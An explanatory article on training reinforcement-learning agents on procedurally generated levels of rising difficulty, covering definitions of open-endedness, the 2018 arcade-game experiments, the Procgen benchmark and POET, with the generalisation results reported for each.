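# Training agents on endlessly generated environments of rising difficulty, and whether they generalise

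## What it means to train on endless environments and to generalise from them

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns how to act by trial and error, guided by rewards. Researchers long trained such programs on one fixed task, often a single video game, and then scored them on that same task. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, noted that this habit had produced programs that perform badly when the task changes even slightly. Researchers can instead write a second program that produces new tasks without end, and make the tasks harder as the learner improves. The learner may then pick up skills that carry over to situations outside its training.

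### The learning loop

In reinforcement learning, the learner is called the *agent*, and everything it interacts with is its *environment*. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes their interaction as a loop. The agent takes an action, the environment returns an observation, and the agent uses that observation to update its internal state. It then chooses its next action using its *policy*, the rule that maps its internal state to an action. A reward function assigns a number to what happens, and the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward.

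Suppose an agent is placed in a maze on a square grid. It observes the cells just ahead of it and the compass direction of the exit, and it can turn left, turn right or step forward. It earns a reward of 1 if it reaches the exit and 0 if its time runs out. Its policy is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on thousands of adjustable numbers. At first the agent moves at random. Occasionally it reaches the exit by chance, and the training algorithm adjusts these numbers to make the actions in that attempt more likely. After enough attempts the agent walks straight to the exit.

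An agent trained on only one maze could earn the full reward by memorising a list of turns and ignoring its observations.

### Seeds, settings and levels

A maze *generator* removes that shortcut by building a new maze for each attempt. Suppose the generator has two settings, the length of the grid's side and the number of wall blocks, and also takes a *random seed*, a whole number that fixes every random choice the program makes. The same seed with the same settings always yields the same maze, and a different seed almost always yields another. Each maze is called a *level*. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, describe this arrangement as an environment with free parameters, in which the designer leaves the positions of the obstacles open and any choice of positions completes one level.

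A maze grid of only 10 by 10 cells allows about 2.4 × 10²³ placements of 25 blocks, and each placement leaves 5,550 ways to put the start and the exit on the remaining cells. Published experiments use similar settings. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) reports training on mazes with 0 to 60 blocks, and on a sparser version with a budget of 25 blocks.

Kirk and colleagues distinguish generators that accept only a seed from those whose settings a researcher can control. With only a seed, a researcher can generate another maze but cannot request one with more walls, and so cannot easily test whether the agent copes with more walls. They recommend combining the two approaches, so that the researcher controls the properties under study and random generation fills in the detail.

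A practically unlimited number of levels may still contain little variety. If the generator places 25 blocks at random on the 10-by-10 grid, most levels are open floor with scattered obstacles. Even a structure as simple as a straight wall across the interior of the grid with a single gap appears in only about one level in 7,000, based on a count of the possible placements, and two such walls practically never appear in the same level. Dennis and colleagues likewise note that uniformly random placement is unlikely to produce any walls in their own mazes. An agent can therefore train on a vast number of different levels and get hardly any practice at backing out of a long dead end.

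More elaborate generators produce more detailed levels but have the same limitation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) gives the example of a short script that generates levels based on the dungeon game NetHack. The script chooses among lava, water and ice, draws two rivers, adds monsters at random spots and turns 5% of the floor into trees. Each seed gives a different map, but there are always two rivers. Changing the rules or the goal gives greater variety. A generator that also produced levels with locked doors and keys, or levels in which the agent must push crates onto marked cells, would cover several *kinds of environment*.

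### Why a fixed set of levels stops teaching

Suppose that a researcher draws 100 mazes once and trains the agent on those and no others. The agent improves for a while and then stalls. Many training algorithms compare each attempt with the average result, and strengthen the actions that led to something better. On a maze that the agent always solves, every attempt earns 1 and the average is 1. On a maze that it never solves, every attempt earns 0 and the average is 0. In both cases no attempt stands out, and the algorithm has nothing to strengthen. The useful levels lie in between, where some attempts succeed and others fail. (Later methods put numbers on this: *learnability* is p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on a level, and *regret* is the best achievable score on a level minus the agent's own.)

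Learning to solve moderately hard mazes can help an agent occasionally solve harder ones, so the levels that are useful for training change as it learns. A fixed set eventually runs out of useful levels, leaving only mazes the agent has mastered and mazes far too hard for it, perhaps including a few whose exit is walled off. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (Jiang, 2023) describes this as a basic limit of training in simulation, because learning ends once the agent masters its set of environments.

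The argument is exact only for all-or-nothing rewards. If the reward also depends on speed, an agent that always finds the exit can still learn shorter routes. Agents that lose every match of a combat game may also still learn, because such games often give smaller rewards along the way, for eliminating opponents for instance. Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco (2026), in *Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs*, describe a team of agents that lost every match in a combat task from the game StarCraft but had nearly found a winning strategy. Further training on the same task turned most of the defeats into wins.

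The simplest remedy for a stalled training set is *domain randomisation*, which draws levels at random from the whole generator regardless of the agent's results. The idea became popular in robotics, where engineers varied their simulators widely in the hope that the real world would fall somewhere inside the range. Jiang considers it a strong baseline in many cases. But the generator doesn't adjust the mix of levels as the agent improves. Early in training most mazes may be too hard, and later nearly all are too easy, so the agent gets levels it can still learn from only by chance. Kirk and colleagues also point out that heavier randomisation makes learning slower and more difficult.

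*Adaptive difficulty* sets the difficulty of new levels according to the agent's recent results. A simple rule for the maze might add two blocks whenever the agent solves more than 80 of its last 100 mazes, and remove two whenever it solves fewer than 20. A choice of training levels that changes in this way is called a *curriculum*. Difficulty alone is a poor target because, as Dennis and colleagues observe, a generator whose only objective is to make the agent fail has an incentive to make the exit unreachable.

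### What "open-ended" means

Researchers often call this style of training *open-ended learning*, but the term has no settled meaning. In *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) counted more than 200 machine-learning papers that used it in 2022, and found very few attempts to define it. They define open-endedness as a property of a process that produces things over time, such as levels, goals or behaviours. An observer considers the process open-ended if, at any moment, it will still go on to produce something the observer regards as new.

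The process must therefore produce infinitely many distinct things. The 10-by-10 maze generator does not qualify, because it can produce only a finite number of levels. A generator that keeps enlarging the grid forever could qualify. So could a process that asks an agent to count to 1, then to 2, then to 3 and so on, which Sigaud and colleagues give as a trivial example. They suggest that a more demanding observer might require the novelty to be substantial or interesting.

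Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, call a system open-ended if its output is both novel and learnable to an observer. The observer uses a statistical model to predict the output, and L(t, T) is the model's expected error in predicting the output at time T after seeing everything up to time t. The system is *novel* if, for every t and every later T, some still later T′ has L(t, T′) > L(t, T), so that less predictable output always lies ahead. It is *learnable* if L(t′, T) < L(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T, so that seeing more history always reduces the expected error.

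This definition differs from the earlier one in requiring learnability, which Hughes and colleagues illustrate with the example of a noisy television. A television that shows random noise is learnable, but it stops being novel once the observer has learned the statistics of the noise. If someone keeps switching it to a new, arbitrary kind of noise, it stays novel but is not learnable, because earlier channels do not help the observer predict the next one. The scattered-block maze generator is like the television without the switching. An observer soon learns that each level consists of 25 blocks in random places, and after that no level is less predictable than the last, even if no two are the same.

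Neither definition is easy to apply to a real experiment, because no experiment can run for ever to test whether the novelty continues. Hughes and colleagues therefore define a weaker notion, *finite* open-endedness, which holds only up to some time horizon.

Zhu and Van Roy (2026) give a newer definition in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*. They argue that an agent can keep producing novel and learnable behaviour without getting better at anything, so their definition requires that improvement continually require new useful information. Their measure, the *bit-equivalent* of a reward level, is the least information about the environment needed to choose an action with that expected reward. An environment is open-ended if some agent can make the average bit-equivalent of its rewards grow at least in proportion to time. So far they have developed the idea only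 for bandits, simple problems in which an agent repeatedly picks an option and receives an uncertain payoff, so it does not yet apply directly to mazes. One theorem may still be relevant, since it shows that an infinite supply of options with statistically independent payoffs is not open-ended, because the bit-equivalent then grows no faster than the logarithm of time.

The phrase "endless environments" covers three separate properties. *Endless supply* means that the program never runs out of levels. *Variety* means that the levels call for different skills. *Difficulty that follows the agent* means that the choice of levels depends on the agent's results. Domain randomisation on the scattered-block grid has endless supply but little variety, and its difficulty does not follow the agent. Fifty hand-built puzzles with fifty sets of rules have variety but a limited supply. A rule that adds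 blocks as the agent improves provides new levels and adjusts their difficulty, but may still train only one skill. *OMNI* (2023) addresses a related problem, in which a curriculum that favours tasks with visible learning progress gets stuck on endless variants of dull tasks. The method uses a language model to predict which tasks people would find interesting, and cuts the sampling weight of the boring ones to a thousandth.

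### Overfitting and the distance of a test

An agent *overfits* when it learns something that works in training but fails elsewhere. *Overfitting to levels* means relying on facts about particular levels. After long training on the same 100 mazes, an agent may recognise a maze by its first corridor and replay a stored route, which does not work in a maze from a new seed. *Overfitting to a generator* means relying on habits that suit whatever that generator produces. On a floor with scattered blocks, an agent does well if it heads for the exit and sidesteps anything in the way. This habit works on almost every seed, so testing on new seeds from the same generator does not reveal the overfitting. An agent with the same habit gets stuck in the nearest dead end of a hedge maze, where the path to the exit often begins by leading away from it.

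A common measure of overfitting is the *generalisation gap*, the score on training levels minus the score on test levels. Kirk and colleagues warn against relying on it alone, since an agent that acts at random scores equally badly on both and has a gap of about zero. The gap also depends on where the test levels come from. Most of the relevant tests are *zero-shot*, meaning the agent gets no further training on the test task, but they vary a good deal in how much the test tasks differ from the training tasks.

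A *same-generator test* uses unseen levels from the generator that made the training levels. For the maze agent, this means new seeds. Kirk and colleagues note that when an agent has trained on all but a few held-back seeds, such a test checks for little beyond memorisation. If the generator's settings can be controlled, the test can be made harder. An agent that has trained on grids of up to 10 by 10 can be tested on a 20 by 20 grid, which is *extrapolation*. If it has seen large grids only with few blocks and small grids only with many, a large grid with many blocks tests it on a new combination of familiar values. Even in these harder tests, the same program still scatters the blocks.

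A *new-kind test* uses the same simulator or suite as training, with either a kind of environment withheld from training or tasks that people made by hand. For the maze agent, a hand-drawn labyrinth with long corridors would count, as would a maze with a locked door and a key if the training levels had no doors. Dennis and colleagues tested their agents on hand-designed mazes. In a new-kind test, the agent has the same kinds of observations and controls as in training, and the people who chose the test often also built the generator.

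An *outside test* uses something that the generator's designers did not build. The maze agent might attempt a navigation benchmark from another research group, or steer a small wheeled robot through a real corridor. Success on such a test is hard to attribute to quirks of the generator. Failure is more ambiguous, because the agent may have learned to navigate well and still fail because of slipping wheels or an unfamiliar camera image.

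An agent's score on generated levels can rise because it has memorised routes, because it has learned a habit that suits the way one program places blocks, or because it has learned a method of finding exits that would also work in mazes of a very different design. We therefore can't tell from a rising score alone whether what the agent has learned will work elsewhere.

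## Arcade-style games: how many levels it takes to stop memorising

Two early series of experiments with arcade-style games, in 2018 and 2020, measured how much of an agent's score came from memorising its training levels. The 2018 experiments also adjusted the difficulty of generated levels to the agent's results, and tested the trained agents on levels that people had designed. The 2020 experiments did not adapt difficulty and focused on the simpler question of how many levels an agent must train on before it plays new levels as well as old ones.

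### Four generators with a difficulty setting

In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) used four games from the General Video Game AI framework, a collection of more than 160 small games. In Zelda, the player must grab a key and leave through a door while avoiding or killing monsters. In Frogs, a version of the arcade game Frogger, the player crosses roads and rivers to reach a goal at the top of the screen. In Solarfox, the player is always moving and must collect every gem without touching a bullet or the edges of the level. In Boulderdash, the player must collect at least ten gems and then reach an exit while boulders fall and enemies attack.

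The researchers studied the human-designed levels of each game and wrote a generator to produce similar ones. The Zelda generator builds a maze, removes some walls at random, and puts the key, door and monsters far from the player. The Frogs generator places the player at the bottom and the goal at the top, turns each row between them into a road, a river or a strip of forest, and adds cars and floating logs. The Solarfox generator lays out gems in one half or one quarter of the map and copies the pattern onto the rest. The Boulderdash generator creates a cave-like layout and scatters the player, door, gems and enemies around it.

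Each generator takes a difficulty between 0 and 1. A higher value adds more objects that can kill the player or be collected, and makes the layout harder to navigate. In Frogs and Boulderdash, it also enlarges the playing area. Justesen and colleagues estimate that there are around 10⁸ possible levels at low difficulties and 10²⁴ at high ones.

The adaptive rule, *Progressive PCG* (for procedural content generation), starts the difficulty at 0, raises it by 0.01 after every win and lowers it by 0.01 after every loss. Twelve copies of the game run in parallel and share one difficulty value. The difficulty climbs only while the agent wins more than half its games, and it settles where the agent wins about half. Learnability, a measure that came into use later, is highest when the agent wins half its games. For comparison, other agents trained on generated levels with the difficulty fixed at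 1.

Justesen and colleagues tested the agents on 30 unseen generated levels at difficulty 0.5, 30 more at difficulty 1, and the five human-designed levels of each game. The generated levels test whether the agents generalise to new levels from the same generator, and the human-designed ones test whether they generalise to a new kind of level.

### What the agents learned in each game

The researchers also trained some Zelda agents only on human-designed levels, and these agents clearly memorised them. After 60 million steps on a single level, agents scored 6.97 out of 8 on that level. On the other four levels they scored between −0.58 and 0.07, and on three they did worse than an agent pressing buttons at random. Agents trained on four levels scored high on all four but only 1.91 on the fifth.

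The following scores are for agents that trained on generated levels. The human-designed figures are averages over the five levels.

| Game and training steps | Test levels | Fixed difficulty 1 | Adaptive difficulty | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zelda, 100 million | Generated, difficulty 1 | 4.38 | 4.51 | 6.87 |
| | Human-designed | 1.39 | 2.41 | 8.40 |
| Frogs, 40 million | Generated, difficulty 1 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
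| | Human-designed | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Solarfox, 40 million | Generated, difficulty 1 | 32.43 | 21.40 | 51.83 |
| | Human-designed | 28.39 | 17.30 | 46.00 |
| Boulderdash, 60 million | Generated, difficulty 1 | 8.32 | 4.86 | 29.80 |
| | Human-designed | 6.97 | 1.77 | 50.00 |

Frogs provides the strongest evidence for adaptive difficulty. A player scores 1 for a win and otherwise nothing, so an agent that starts on full-sized levels must cross every road and river by luck before it gets any reward to learn from. The agents with fixed difficulty made no progress in 40 million steps. At low difficulty, the generator shrinks the playing area so that a beginner can reach the goal. The agents with adaptive difficulty progressed from there to the maximum difficulty of 1, and won 57% of the hardest generated levels.

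Yet the same agents won none of the five human-designed Frogs levels. One has a river on the player's starting row, which the generator never produces. Justesen and colleagues could not fully explain the failures on the other four. The agents had learned to handle unseen levels from the generator, but that skill didn't carry over to human-designed levels of the same game.

In Boulderdash and Solarfox the adaptive rule did worse than fixed difficulty, because training never reached the hard levels. The Boulderdash difficulty stalled at about 0.2. Boulders and enemies killed the agent soon after they began to appear, the losses cancelled the wins, and the rule went on supplying easy levels. On the human-designed levels these agents averaged 1.77 points, slightly less than the 2.05 that random play earned. In Solarfox the adaptive agents hovered around the starting position and picked up nearby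 gems, probably because easy levels put the gems there. (The Solarfox comparison is weak, as it rests on three adaptive runs and a single run at fixed difficulty.)

The scoring systems probably explain much of the difference from Frogs. Boulderdash and Solarfox award points along the way, so an agent can learn at difficulty 1 even if it loses every game. The adaptive rule counted only wins and losses, so it held the Boulderdash agents at a difficulty where they won about half the time. That success rate ought to be ideal for learning, but they stayed stuck there. A moderate success rate shows that an agent could still improve on a level, but it doesn't guarantee that the training algorithm will find the improvement, or that the improvement will help on harder levels.

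The experiment also included no agent trained on levels whose difficulty was drawn at random between 0 and 1 (domain randomisation). The Frogs result therefore shows that agents needed some easy levels, but not that the difficulty had to adjust to their results, since a random mixture might have worked too.

How well the agents handled human-designed levels varied widely between games. In Solarfox, the fixed-difficulty agent earned 63% of the maximum on hard generated levels and 62% on human-designed ones. The adaptive Zelda agents fell from 66% to 29%, and the fixed-difficulty Boulderdash agents from 28% to 14%. To look for a reason in the levels, Justesen and colleagues generated 1,000 hard levels for each game, compressed each level to a point on a two-dimensional map and added the human-designed levels. The human-designed Solarfox levels fell inside clusters of generated levels. The Boulderdash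 ones all fell far outside, perhaps because human designers left a fixed amount of open space while the generator made irregular caves.

Zelda fits this account less well. Its human-designed levels fell within the same cluster as the generated ones, yet scores still dropped by more than half. Two coordinates can't preserve much of a maze's structure, so levels that look close on the map may need very different routes. On the fifth human-designed level, agents trained on only the other four scored 1.91, while the adaptive agents scored 0.88 after more training on an endless supply of generated levels. This is only one test level, but it suggests that a few well-chosen levels may prepare agents better than an unlimited number of unsuitable ones.

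### Procgen: from 100 levels to 100,000

Four games and a handful of human-designed levels were too few to show how many levels an agent needs before it stops memorising them, so researchers at OpenAI built a larger test bed. They had already released CoinRun, a platform game in which the player dodges saws, enemies and pits to reach a coin at the far right. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) introduced Procgen, a suite of 16 games with CoinRun as the first. Miner and Leaper, also in the suite, drew on Boulderdash and Frogs from the 2018 experiments.

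Every Procgen game has its own generator, which varies the layout, the graphics, and the positions and timing of objects. All 16 games show the agent a 64 by 64 pixel colour image and accept the same 15 actions, so researchers can use one training program for every game, though an agent normally learns one game at a time. The games have an easy and a hard setting, but levels within each setting vary widely. Mazes, for example, range from 3 by 3 cells to 25 by 25. The standard set-up does not adapt to the agent's results, though later researchers added rules for replaying selected levels.

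For each game, Cobbe and colleagues drew training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. They trained agents on each set for 200 million steps, using the hard setting and PPO, a standard algorithm, then measured their scores on unseen levels. In almost every game, agents with small training sets overfitted badly. Closing the generalisation gap took as many as 10,000 levels.

Every agent trained for the same total number of steps, so an agent with 100 levels got on average two million steps of practice on each, while an agent with 10,000 levels got 20,000 and still played new levels better. The figure of 10,000 varies from game to game and applies to one algorithm, one network and one length of training. For routine comparisons the researchers recommended 500 levels, which is near the point where agents begin to generalise. They still found heavy overfitting in most games at that size. In a few games,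 the gap between performance on training levels and new levels was small only because the agents did poorly on both.

In many Procgen games, once the training set passed a certain size, adding levels also raised the agent's score on the training levels themselves. An agent trained on thousands of levels did better on them than another agent did on its few hundred. Cobbe and colleagues had not seen this effect in ordinary supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples and its training score usually drops as examples are added, because it is harder to fit them all.

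Cobbe and colleagues attribute this to an implicit curriculum. A large random set includes many easy levels, where an agent can learn skills that later get it through hard ones. As an extreme test of this idea, they trained agents on a single hard level in each of eight games, chosen so that random play would almost never earn a reward. These agents scored zero on average after 200 million steps, even though the same algorithm makes progress when it trains on a range of levels. The same problem held back the fixed-difficulty agents in Frogs. In Procgen, the easy levels turn up by chance. The researchers did not remove them from a large set to see whether the benefit would disappear, so the explanation is plausible but not directly tested.

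A striking demonstration of memorisation used levels in a fixed order. Each attempt began on the first level. A success took the agent to the next level, and a failure ended the attempt. Training on a classic Atari game is similar, since every attempt opens on the same screen. In principle the agent could reach any number of levels, but it rarely got beyond the twentieth. In most games the agents became competent on the first several levels, so judging by their training scores, they appeared to be learning to play.

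Cobbe and colleagues then tested the same agents on levels in random order, and the apparent progress almost vanished. They had learned next to nothing about the game in general. In training, every attempt had restarted at the first level, so the agents had mostly practised on the first few levels, even though the generator could produce endless new ones.

All these tests use the generator that made the training levels, so Procgen measures only how well agents generalise to similar levels. The human-designed levels used in 2018 differed more from the training levels, and the Frogs agents show how much performance can drop between the two kinds of test.

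### What has narrowed the gap since 2020

Most recent work trains on 200 easy levels for 25 million steps. A generator can produce 10,000 levels just as easily, and in a simulator using more levels is the obvious remedy for memorising, but researchers have kept the training sets small because they want methods that get more out of limited experience. To combine results from the 16 games, they rescale each score so that 1 is roughly the best achievable and 0 is roughly what an agent can learn to score without seeing the screen.

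Larger networks were the earliest improvement. Cobbe and colleagues found that making a network called IMPALA two or four times as wide raised scores on unseen levels, while the small network then common in Atari research barely learned. Later work has shown that the network's arrangement also matters. In *Impoola*, Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025) found one such improvement through a programming mistake. They had meant to prune the whole IMPALA network but shrank only one layer, which held 84% of its parameters, and the agent still played well.

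They then made the network average each visual feature over the entire image before passing it to the oversized layer. This makes the layer far smaller and the agent less sensitive to exactly where things appear on the screen. The largest version scored 17% higher on unseen levels than the largest IMPALA network, with 35% fewer parameters. The gains were biggest in games where the view does not follow the player, so the same object can appear anywhere in the image. This fits the idea that the older network had memorised positions, among other things.

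Sharper images also help agents generalise. At 64 by 64 pixels, it can be hard to tell which way a small fish or aircraft is facing. In *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026) rendered the same Procgen levels at up to 112 by 112 pixels. On unseen levels, the averaging network reached 0.674 at the highest resolution, while the ordinary IMPALA network peaked at 0.527. Most agents scored about 0.9 on their 200 training levels. For the widest averaging network, the gap between training and unseen scores shrank from about 0.3 at the lowest resolution to 0.23 at the highest. Resolution made less difference when the number of training levels was unlimited, which would make sense if a wide range of levels already supplies some of what sharper images add.

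The learning algorithm also affects which changes improve generalisation. In *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale*, Jesson and Jiang (2024) used VSOP, an algorithm designed to explore more than PPO. They let the agent see its last 16 frames instead of one, added filters that pick up patterns across time, and doubled the width of the network. The mean score on unseen levels rose from 0.42 to 0.64. When they gave PPO the same kind of filters and the last eight frames, it did not improve, and in some games it got worse. They suspect that PPO gathers too little new information to use the extra capacity, and that a bigger network may then memorise more, but they did not test this.

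We can roughly compare their system with the high-resolution one, because both groups also report an average over the middle half of their results. On that measure, the 2024 system scored 0.70 and the 2026 system 0.674. The groups collected their scores differently, so this is weak evidence that the 2024 system is better. Both scores are well below the 0.9 that the high-resolution agents achieved on levels they had practised.

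Other remedies change the training data or restrain the network. Data augmentation randomly alters the training images, for instance by shifting or recolouring them, so the agent cannot rely on incidental details. In *Impoola*, Trumpp and colleagues list it among the methods that had already improved generalisation on Procgen, along with extra training objectives that teach the network to ignore irrelevant differences. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) describes a penalty that favours simpler functions. With 500 hard training levels, the penalty raised final scores on unseen levels in Dodgeball, Fruitbot and StarPilot, and sped up learning in Jumper.

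Recorded play can also help. In *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments*, Andres, Schäfer and colleagues (2023) had agents imitate recordings from earlier training runs, either before or during their own training. In the two Procgen games tested, Ninja and Climber, the variety of the recordings mattered more than the quality of the play. This agrees with the level-count experiments. An agent that imitates mediocre play across many levels has less good play to copy on each one, but it is less likely to mistake the details of a few levels for the rules of the game.

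None of these methods has closed the gap at 200 levels, and adding levels remains the most dependable remedy. Some of the strongest recent Procgen results come from training on unlimited levels. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, trained an agent called Dreamer, which learns to predict the consequences of its actions and practises on those predictions. On the hard setting, it outscored two specialised algorithms within 50 million steps. This shows that Dreamer learns quickly across the generator's full range, but it doesn't measure the gap between training and unseen levels, because the agent had no separate set of training levels.

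In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) critiques how generalisation is measured in Procgen. An agent's network assigns a probability to each action, and a researcher can test the agent either by drawing actions according to those probabilities or by always taking the most likely one. Keshari tested identical agents both ways. In Miner, drawing actions scored 5.93 on unseen levels, about five times the 1.17 from random play on the same levels, while always taking the most likely action scored 0.60, worse than random play. In Fruitbot, always taking the most likely action did better, scoring 25.79 against 22.89 for drawing actions.

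The same agent can therefore appear to generalise well or not at all, depending on how its actions are chosen during testing, which many researchers never specify. Keshari examined the code behind twelve earlier Procgen projects. Eleven tested on unseen levels, and all eleven drew actions at random, nine of them without an explicit setting for evaluation. Keshari does not claim that any published result is wrong. Most of the new experiments stopped at 8 million steps, about a third of the usual length, when agents are still unsure of their actions and the method of choosing them matters most.

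Comparing scores with random play can also reveal memorisation that the gap between training and unseen levels alone can hide. In Heist, a maze game with coloured keys and locks, agents scored 2.88 on unseen levels after 8 million steps, which Keshari could not distinguish from random play's 3.15. Extending training to 25 million steps raised the score on the 200 training levels to 6.94, about twice what random play earned there, but did not change the score on unseen levels.

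## POET: obstacle courses that evolve together with their walkers

The adaptive rule in the 2018 arcade experiments offered only one route from easy levels to hard ones, and in Boulderdash the agents got stuck on it. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, by Wang, Lehman and colleagues at Uber AI Labs (2019), tried many routes at once. Its program grows a population of obstacle courses, trains a separate walker on each, and copies walkers from one course to another when that helps. Some of these walkers cross terrain where direct training failed, but they tend to do poorly on each other's courses.

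### How courses and walkers evolve

The walker is a simulated two-legged body that moves from left to right in a two-dimensional world. Four motors turn its hips and knees. A small neural network controls the motors using 24 input numbers, ten of which are distances to the surrounding terrain. The walker earns points for moving forward, loses a few for tilting or straining its motors, and loses 100 if it falls. It solves a course by reaching the far end with at least 230 points.

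The generator builds a course from settings for stump height, gap width, the height and number of stairs, and ground roughness. POET stores the random seed with the settings, so each course is one fixed level.

A run starts with flat ground and an untrained walker. Every walker then trains on its own course by *evolution strategies*, an algorithm that makes 512 copies of the walker's network, adds random noise to the weights of each, and scores them on the course. It then shifts the original weights towards the noise that led to high scores. The weights θ become θ + (α/(nσ)) Σ E(θ + σεᵢ)εᵢ, where E is the score, εᵢ the noise in copy i, σ the size of the noise, n the number of copies and α the learning rate.

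POET periodically creates new courses from existing ones whose walkers score at least 200. It copies the parent course's settings, moves some of them up or down by a small step, and picks a new seed. It then tests the parent's walker on the new course and discards the course if the score is below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy). Because this rule depends on score rather than completion, a course can enter the population before any walker can finish it.

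POET ranks the remaining courses by novelty, the average distance between a course's settings and those of its five nearest neighbours among all current and past courses. It admits the most novel courses and retires the oldest once the population exceeds its limit (20 courses in the 2019 experiments).

POET also regularly tests each walker on all the other current courses, before and after one step of training there. If the best candidate from elsewhere outscores a course's current walker, a copy of that candidate replaces the walker and continues training there.

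### Direct training and a straight path

To test whether POET was needed to solve such courses, Wang and colleagues took five that it had created and solved, and trained new walkers on each from scratch with the same algorithm. They made five attempts at each course, of up to 16,000 training steps each. The best scores were 17.9 on wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground, 13.6 on high stumps, 24.0 on a steep staircase and 19.2 on a course that mixed obstacles, all far below the pass mark of 230. The walkers had learned to move forward and then freeze in front of the first serious obstacle, which gives up the points beyond it but avoids the 100-point penalty for a fall.

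Four of those five courses had only one type of obstacle, so they were not the hardest that POET can make. The researchers used a stronger comparison for harder targets, training a new walker on a direct sequence of courses of rising difficulty. They rated courses by how many of three criteria they met: stumps at least 2.4 high, gaps at least 6.0 wide and roughness of at least 4.5. These thresholds are 1.2, 2 and 4.5 times the values in a standard "hardcore" version of the task. From three POET runs they picked 18 solved courses, six each that met one, two or three criteria. The new walker began on flat ground, and whenever it scored 200, the obstacle settings moved a step closer to those of the target. It had as many training steps as POET had spent on the target and its ancestors.

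This sequence often reached the targets that met one criterion. It failed on those that met two, which POET had solved after an average of 1,180 rounds, and on those that met three, which POET had solved after an average of 2,178.

The comparison favours POET in one respect, because the researchers chose the targets from courses it had already solved. POET cannot aim at a course picked in advance, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot guarantee reaching one. The training budget also excluded courses outside the target's line of ancestors, although the run had to maintain those too. The experiment therefore shows that POET solves some hard courses that a direct sequence does not. It does not show how often POET would solve a given hard course.

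### Why a detour can succeed

One POET run illustrates what the direct sequence lacks. The walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle forward without fully standing up. This worked, and further training only refined the shuffle, presumably because a half-learned upright gait would have scored worse. At round 400, POET generated a variant of the flat course with small stumps, and a copy of the shuffling walker kept tripping over them. Standing up helped there, and after several hundred rounds the walker could stand and jump. At round 1,175, POET copied it back to the flat course, where it outscored the walker already there.

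After 3,000 rounds of training on flat ground, the upright gait scored 349 and the original shuffle 309. The flat course could reward an upright gait once a walker had one, but it gave a shuffling walker no incentive to develop one. A researcher designing a sequence for flat ground would be unlikely to add stumps, and a sequence of ever higher stumps would never return to flat ground. POET keeps many courses going and repeatedly checks whether a skill from one works on another, without predicting which detours will help.

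Wang and colleagues also ran POET three times with these transfers switched off. Those runs solved no courses that met all three criteria.

### Enhanced POET and its count of solved courses

The first version of POET could generate only a few types of obstacle, which limited how far its courses could evolve. It measured novelty by comparing the settings for those obstacles, so a different generator would have needed a new measure. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced both the generator and the novelty measure.

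The new measure compares courses by how walkers rank on them, so a course counts as new if it favours different walkers. POET runs all current and past walkers on a course, clips very low and very high scores so that differences among hopeless or fully competent walkers don't count, and converts the scores to ranks between −0.5 and 0.5. Suppose three walkers rank (0.5, 0, −0.5) on flat ground. If a slightly bumpy course gives the same ranking, its distance from flat ground is 0, however different it looks. If a course with stumps reverses the order to (−0.5, 0, 0.5), the distance is √2 (about 1.41). On the original obstacles, POET needed 82% more computation with the new measure than with the hand-made one to produce courses of similar variety and difficulty.

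The new generator is a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. Mutations add nodes and connections to the network, so the landscapes start flat or sloping and become more complex. In principle, it can generate any landscape.

The researchers also made transfers stricter by requiring a visitor to beat the best of the resident's last five scores, both before and after a step of training. Visitors then replaced 22% of residents, down from 50%, and POET reached the same difficulty with about a fifth less computation. Many of the earlier transfers had probably happened because a visitor that was no better than the resident had a lucky run.

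With these changes, the researchers repeated the comparison with direct training and also tried PPO, the standard algorithm from the Procgen experiments. Neither algorithm solved any course from late in the POET runs when trained on it directly, so the 2019 result was not just a weakness of evolution strategies. A gradual sequence, which raised the ground from flat to its full height in fifty steps, also fell well short on the late courses.

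To measure progress over a whole run, Wang and colleagues proposed the *accumulated number of novel environments created and solved*, or ANNECS. A course counts if it was neither too hard nor too easy for the walkers the run had produced so far, and if some walker later solved it. In the original POET, the count levelled off after about 20,000 rounds. In Enhanced POET, it was still rising when the experiment ended at 60,000 rounds, though a little more slowly after 30,000. Enhanced POET changed both the algorithm and the generator, but the researchers attribute the original's levelling off mainly to its generator, which ran out of new courses. They expect that even the richer generator will eventually run out of courses a two-legged body can physically cross.

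The count excludes impossible courses and ones that an existing walker finds easy, so neither can make it rise. It doesn't measure how much any single walker can do, because it is the same whether one walker solves a thousand courses or a thousand walkers each solve a different one.

### Many specialists and no general walker

Wang and colleagues took the first 80 courses that one run had created and solved, and tried each course's walker on all 80. Early walkers mostly failed on courses from much later in the run. Later walkers also had limited success on earlier courses, which they should have managed if the courses differed only in difficulty. The researchers found no walker that could solve all or most of the courses, and concluded that POET creates specialists.

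This follows from the design, because each walker trains on one unchanging course at a time and nothing in the algorithm rewards it for remembering how to cross its ancestors' courses. That the walkers keep solving harder courses is good evidence that the population as a whole is progressing, but not that any walker has learned to walk over terrain in general.

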